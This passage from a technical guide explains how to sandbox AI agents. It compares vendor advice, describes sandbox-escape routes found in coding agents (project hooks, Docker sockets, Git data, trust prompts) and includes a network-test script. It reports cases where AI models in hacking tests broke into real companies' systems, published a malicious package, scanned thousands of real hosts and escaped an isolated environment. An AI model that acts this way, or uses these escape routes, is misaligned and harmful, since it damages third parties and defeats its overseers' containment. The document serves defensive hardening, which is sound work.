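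The command doesn't limit running time or the size of the results. The agent's main program should stop the container after, say, 60 seconds, and a disk quota on the host can limit the results folder to 50 megabytes. The main program should also cut off very long printed output, because the company pays for the output sent back to the model. When the session ends, the main program deletes the job's folders.

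The code that first opens the spreadsheet should also run in the container, because file readers have bugs and the supplier controls every byte of the file. An operator who has installed gVisor can run the same container under gVisor by setting one more option.

Few agents run with all of these limits. Velida's health-data agent runs without root, on a quarter of a processor core and 512 megabytes of memory. Velida still lists a shorter set of network destinations, a read-only file system and fewer Linux privileges as improvements to make. The agent has no interpreter, so these gaps matter less than they would for the spreadsheet agent.

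### What an attacker could still do

With these limits, the supplier's cell can no longer reveal the database key, because no key is in the sandbox, but it can still make the totals wrong. The sandbox cannot distinguish a program that leaves out the supplier's credit notes from any other program, and the employee may pay the inflated amount.

The attacker can also add text to the summary. A sentence such as "open this link for the full report" might persuade the employee to send data out, which the container can't do, because the link's address could contain figures from the spreadsheet. The results folder is another risk, because programs outside the sandbox may act on the files in it.

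The hostile cell also reaches the model, which chooses the agent's next action outside the container. No setting in the Docker command would stop the agent from misusing an email tool, so the tool needs its own limit.

The container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a suitable kernel bug could escape the container and reach the main program and its key.

### Where the official advice differs

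All the guidance recommends some sandbox, but it differs on how strong that sandbox has to be and on what is optional.

| Guidance | Type of sandbox | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's cheat sheet | Development containers, restricted shells, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces | Blocked if the task doesn't need it | Temporary, for the current task |
| NVIDIA, January 2026 | Virtualization recommended, but not mandatory | Limits mandatory | A broker with short-lived tokens recommended |
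| NVIDIA, later in 2026 | Docker, NVIDIA's OpenShell or a virtual machine, hardened against escape | Blocked by default | No lasting secrets within the agent's reach |
| Anthropic, for companies testing its models' hacking skills | A hardened sandbox | Only the connection to the model, by default | Keys for the model outside the sandbox |

OWASP treats a development container and a virtual machine as alternatives. In its January guidance, NVIDIA lists development containers among the sandboxes that leave the host's kernel exposed, and considers even gVisor preferable. In a later post, NVIDIA is closer to OWASP and accepts Docker, perhaps because the agents its red team had attacked had more basic problems. The team usually found open access to the agent, arbitrary code execution, no egress control and readable secrets.

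OWASP and NVIDIA also disagree about where to keep secrets. OWASP's cheat sheet allows environment variables as well as dedicated stores, because it addresses the risk of coding assistants reading a project's files. NVIDIA calls environment variables insecure for any agent that runs commands, since one short command prints them all. NVIDIA is right about agents with a shell. OWASP's advice makes sense only if the variables belong to a process that the agent's code can't inspect.

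Coding agents have different default sandbox settings. At the end of 2025, Claude Code and Codex both used process sandboxes that share the host's kernel. On macOS both used Seatbelt, while on Linux Claude Code used bubblewrap and Codex used Landlock with seccomp. Codex applied its sandbox by default and blocked network access for commands inside it. Claude Code users had to turn the sandbox on, and a proxy outside it then limited network access to a list of permitted sites. Both let commands read most of the disk unless the user added restrictions, which is looser than NVIDIA recommends. Vendors change these settings often, so an operator should check them in the installed version.

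A sandbox for commands may also miss plugin hooks and other parts of the agent, so NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor, preferably under its own user account.

A smaller question is how long a sandbox should last. NVIDIA accepts either a new sandbox for each task or a virtual machine rebuilt on a schedule, such as weekly. A machine kept for a week is more convenient for a developer with a large project, but a hostile program that runs on Friday may find keys and source code left over from Monday. The spreadsheet agent gains nothing from keeping its container between tasks.

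In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC's main recommendations were to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The advice covers company networks in general, but quick patching matters especially for a host whose kernel runs strangers' code.

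### When a closed sandbox was open

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew of the mistake until a review in July, though the earliest incident dates from January. Anthropic started the review only because OpenAI had just disclosed an escape by its own models. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August, and a later search of about 481 million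 records found no others as serious.

Claude Mythos 5 used the open connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real ones. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the break-ins.

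None of the models had to break the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox with the same network settings would not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It also faults the models, which mostly explained away the evidence that the internet was real. Telling the models that they had no internet access was worse than useless as a control, because it helped them conclude that real companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access.

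These models were looking for a target because their task told them to. An injected program in the spreadsheet agent would find the same open connection without any search, since all it has to do is try to send something. So the operator should try first, from inside the sandbox:

```python
import socket

for address, port in [(OUTSIDE, 443), (DATABASE, 5432), (METADATA, 80)]:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((address, port), timeout=3).close()
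        print("OPEN", address)
    except OSError:
        print("blocked", address)
```

The three addresses stand for a server the company runs on the public internet, its invoice database, and the cloud provider's internal service, which can give out access tokens. For the spreadsheet agent, every line should read "blocked", and the agent's main program should not start a job otherwise.

The test has to run with the same image, account and network settings as the real job. It also has to run once from an ordinary machine that can reach all three destinations, because a server that is switched off also shows as "blocked". The test covers only one kind of connection. A fuller test would also look up a name through DNS, try IPv6 addresses, and check that a site missing from the allowlist can't be reached.

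Anthropic's new rules require testers to check the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They also suggest having the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, offline, with people watching and ideally inside a second sandbox. A company that only uses an agent to summarise invoices doesn't need to do all this, but configuration mistakes are evidently common. When Anthropic reviewed its own recent tests, it found no model that had broken out, but it did find several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None of these had led to damage outside the sandbox.

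Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most of them by basic means such as exposed credentials. An operator with a day to spend on security should therefore check network access and credentials before replacing the container with a virtual machine.

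### Is a shared kernel enough for the strongest models?

OpenAI's incident is an exception to that pattern. Its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered Hugging Face's systems. Correct configuration doesn't stop such an attack, so the strength of the sandbox also matters.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) adds evidence on how good models have become at finding unknown routes. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it contained no weak route for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

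In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be about 78%, which would still be alarming.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.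 The institute regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

Zero Energy tested whether a model can take over a network. Escaping a container is a different task, but the result is relevant because both require finding a route that the defenders don't know about. The institute reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. OpenAI considers it one sign of "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its scale, if a model given only a general goal can carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target.

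Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to this question because one of its test suites uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. Both models scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the tiers are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

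The kernel also has many bugs. In a speech covered by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. Many kernel bugs are useless for an escape because they need special hardware or privileges that a container doesn't have, and seccomp can block the requests that others depend on. But an attacker needs only one that works, and each published patch reveals a bug that is still present on every host that hasn't installed it.

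The deployed models' safeguards reduce this risk without removing it. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the safeguards apply only to what Astra itself does. An attacker can write an escape program by hand or with a different model, then deliver it in a package or repository that the agent runs.

For the same reason, the 60-second limit on the spreadsheet agent's programs is only a partial defence. It stops a model from experimenting on the kernel for 15 hours, but a finished escape program may need less than a second to run.

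No published test compares how often current models escape from containers, gVisor and microVMs, so an operator has to choose based on what an escape would give the attacker. A well-patched container is a reasonable choice for the spreadsheet agent if its host does nothing else and holds little of value, which means moving the agent's main program and its key to another machine. A container is a poor choice if the host also runs other customers' code, if a strong model has a shell there for hours, or if the model runs with its safeguards off. Those agents should have their own kernel, in a microVM or a full virtual machine. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation after the incidents, and it has its own models attack the virtualization software to find weaknesses first.

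Even when the sandbox is a virtual machine, the firewall that controls outbound traffic should run on separate network equipment. Code that takes over the guest's kernel can switch off a firewall inside the guest, and code that escapes to the host can switch off one there. A separate firewall keeps working in both cases, so the attacker still has no open route for sending data out.

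## What must stay out of a sandboxed agent's reach?

An agent in a virtual machine with no network connection can still get code to run on a developer's laptop by writing a file that a program on the laptop later runs. The sandbox works as designed and lets the agent write only in the project folder. But the developer has the same folder open in an editor, which runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions.

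Editors and their extensions routinely run project files without asking the user. One extension starts the project's Python interpreter to identify it, another calls Git to check for changes, and a task runner executes commands from a settings file. This was reasonable when colleagues wrote those files, but it is dangerous when an agent writes them after reading an untrusted web page.

### What Pillar Security found

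Pillar Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, spent several months testing Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In July 2026 its researchers, Cohen and colleagues, published seven issues. In almost every case, a trusted component outside the sandbox ran, loaded or accepted something the agent had written, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

| Issue | Product | What acted for the agent | Vendor's response |
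|---|---|---|---|
| Hook settings in the project | Cursor | Cursor's hook runner | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Task settings in the project | Antigravity | The editor's task runner | Downgraded |
| Altered Python interpreter | Cursor | The Python extension | Fixed |
| Git data under an unusual name | Cursor | The Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Access to a container service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop | Fixed by Cursor only |
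| Sandbox that allows whatever it doesn't forbid | Antigravity | Features of macOS | Downgraded |
| Command trusted by its name | Codex | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

Four of the seven affected Cursor, but that is weak evidence that Cursor was the least safe of the four products. The researchers chose where to look, and Cursor fixed everything they reported. Google did not patch either of the Antigravity issues, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. (The Antigravity file-search flaw, which Google did fix, was a separate report.)

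### Configuration that contains commands

A project's settings often include commands for a program to run, such as hooks, and it can be hard to know which settings matter. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* describes a flaw that let Cursor run commands from a project settings file when the agent finished its turn, without separate approval. The file belonged to Claude Code, another company's product, whose hooks Cursor also read, so an operator who had protected only Cursor's own settings would have left it exposed.

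The sandbox should make configuration and hooks read-only, including files that don't exist yet. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox left one project settings file unprotected if it was missing at startup, though it protected another, as NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* explains. Hostile code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks to it, which would later run with the developer's own permissions. An operator can prevent this by putting an empty file at each protected path before the sandbox starts, or by making the whole settings folder read-only.

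Codex keeps a project's Git data read-only, even when the project holds only a pointer to data stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also protects two folders of agent settings, each "when it exists as a directory", so it is worth testing what happens when they don't exist. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* also protects the folder that tells an editor how to build a development container.

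A list of protected file and folder names can be incomplete. Cursor's sandbox rules for Git data relied on paths, but Git doesn't require its folder to have the usual name. It is safer to list the folders the agent may write to, such as source code and documentation, and make the rest read-only. The agent then can't add a dependency, change the build or commit its own work, so a person has to do those things.

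### Services that answer the agent

A developer's machine also runs background services with more power than the sandbox allows. The most common example is Docker, which starts and manages containers. Programs send it commands through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. A sandbox restricts only the agent's own process, so Docker can carry out commands that the sandbox would block if the agent ran them directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* describes a case in Cursor on macOS, where an agent could use Docker to read and change the user's home directory and run commands on the host.

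The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) describes sending nearly the same report to three teams. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but marked it informational and issued no public vulnerability number, because Codex users must explicitly allow access to such sockets. Gemini CLI's team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

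OpenAI's argument depends on the user's settings. According to the company's documentation, the socket allowlist is part of a network proxy that is off by default, and turning on network access without the proxy leaves outbound access unrestricted. Someone who gives Codex network access should therefore also turn on the proxy and check that a command in the sandbox can't reach Docker.

The simplest rule is to keep container-management sockets out of the sandbox. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) reports that ai-jail, a program for sandboxing agents, mounted Docker's socket inside the sandbox automatically until a user pointed out that this gave the agent the equivalent of administrator rights on the host. Version 1.16.0, released in July, mounts it only on request. Without the socket, an agent can't build containers or run tests that need them. An operator who needs those tests can run a second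 container service inside a disposable virtual machine, where it can't control the laptop.

Some agents also have a built-in way to run commands outside their sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce it. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can therefore let a command run without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had no such process because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. But users couldn't use Cowork if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of it and left only code execution inside.

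### Work on a copy

Read-only settings wouldn't have stopped the Python extension from running an altered interpreter, and an operator can't make a whole project read-only if the agent is supposed to edit it. The remedy is to keep tools that scan the workspace away from the agent's folder by having the agent work on a disposable copy that the developer's editor never opens.

Cloning a project with Git also leaves out its Git hooks and settings. A zip file of a project can contain both, so Git's manual recommends making a clean clone of the unzipped project before running any other Git command in it.

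However, cloning copies every file that belongs to the project, and those can include an agent's settings. Anthropic describes a developer who clones a repository to review a proposed change, then opens it in Claude Code. A hook in the project's settings used to run at that point.

A Git worktree gives an agent its own set of files in seconds, but it normally shares its hooks and configuration with the original project. If the agent can write to that shared data, deleting the worktree may not undo everything the agent changed.

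Disposable copies suit developers better than office workers, who want the finished document in its usual folder. Cowork lets users choose whether Claude can only read the files in a folder, can also change them but not delete them, or can do all three. The second option protects against lost files, but Claude could still write false information into a document or harmful settings into a file that another program will load.

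### One safe handoff

When an agent fixes a rounding error in a company's invoice program, for example, the developer's laptop should receive the fix as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. A reviewer can read a patch from start to finish, but a returned folder may contain thousands of files that nobody looks at.

| Step | Check | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the project into a job folder | The clone is at the reviewed commit | Uncommitted work and local settings stay behind |
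| Start the sandbox | From inside, creating a settings file and contacting Docker both fail | No container tests, and packages may need reinstalling |
| Let the agent edit, test and write the patch | None, since hostile code could fake any result | The developer can't watch the changes in the usual editor |
| Copy the patch out of the sandbox | It is one ordinary file of reasonable size | Images and other binary files need another route |
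| Scan the patch | It changes no settings, hooks, build scripts or links | Legitimate changes to these need a separate request |
| Review the patch | A person understands every changed line | Minutes for a small fix, hours for a large one |
| Test it in a fresh sandbox | The tests pass on exactly the reviewed patch | A second wait for the tests |
| Apply it and delete the job folder | The patch's hash matches the reviewed one | The agent's notes and downloaded packages are gone |

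The Git commands are short. The developer runs the first before the job and the others afterwards, in the original project:

```text
git clone --no-local invoices /jobs/42/project

git apply --numstat --summary /review/42/fix.patch
git apply --check /review/42/fix.patch
git apply /review/42/fix.patch
```

The `--no-local` option makes Git copy everything. Without it, a clone on the same disk may share some stored files with the original, so the sandbox could damage both. The second command lists the files the patch would change, including new and deleted ones, without changing anything. The third checks that the patch fits the developer's version. By default, Git rejects a patch that would write outside the project.

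The agent has to create the patch inside the sandbox, because running Git on the laptop in the agent's folder could execute commands the agent had put in the folder's Git data. The program that copies the patch out has to refuse links, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere on the laptop. For the same reason, Anthropic advises following links before checking whether a path is allowed.

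OpenAI also recommends using patches with Codex, committing often, and reviewing its work like a colleague's. Review is still the weakest step, because if the reviewer misses a hostile line in the invoice program itself, that line runs with the developer's permissions the next time the developer starts the program. The handoff ensures that somebody can read the code before any of it runs on the laptop.

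### Who is responsible for a trusted repository?

Many coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they load its settings. Vendors tend not to consider themselves responsible for what happens after the user says yes. Google downgraded both Antigravity issues as difficult to exploit, in one case citing the need for social engineering or a trusted repository. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that a project could start helper programs in Claude Code as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration.

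This position has some merit, because running a stranger's project has always meant running the stranger's code, and a coding agent that refused to do so would be useless for most development. Anthropic also accepts responsibility for whatever happens before the user answers the prompt. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of project content taking effect before the prompt, and each time it changed Claude Code to wait. But the problem came back in another form. According to *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026), the Git configuration flaws reported in September let a repository run code in Claude Code and Hermes Agent before the user accepted the prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user logged in.

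Researchers object that the user's consent is poorly informed. Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub Copilot's all select "trust" by default, so pressing Enter gives consent. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Gemini CLI's trust prompt lists the helper programs by name, Cursor's mentions them in general terms, and Copilot's doesn't mention them. People also have ordinary reasons to accept, and Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives the examples of a take-home job interview and an open-source project that needs debugging.

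Anthropic's own figures support the researchers on this point. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic saw the same loss of attention that AWS warns about. Those requests were for single actions. Users see the trust prompt less often and may read it more carefully, but given that approval rate, Anthropic has little reason to treat one click as informed consent.

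Consent also covers later changes that the user never saw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by Antunovic, points out that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI save the user's decision to trust a folder, so a folder that was harmless in January stays trusted after another contributor adds a hostile setting in June. It says all three vendors closed the vulnerability report without a fix, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". Claude Code shows no consent prompt on servers that automatically test proposed changes.

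The vendors' argument is weakest when the agent wrote the hostile file itself. In Antigravity's task-settings flaw, the user may have trusted the repository when its settings were harmless, before injected text led the agent to add dangerous ones. The user's earlier trust is a poor reason to treat the agent's changes as approved.

Vendors could narrow the dispute by tying each approval to a hash of the settings that can run commands, and asking again when those settings change. They change rarely, so this would add few prompts. For automated servers, Adversa AI, quoted by SecurityWeek, advises running Claude Code only on branches whose changes somebody has already reviewed. A developer who has to open a stranger's project today can use a disposable machine without keys, where a wrong answer to the trust prompt would do little harm.
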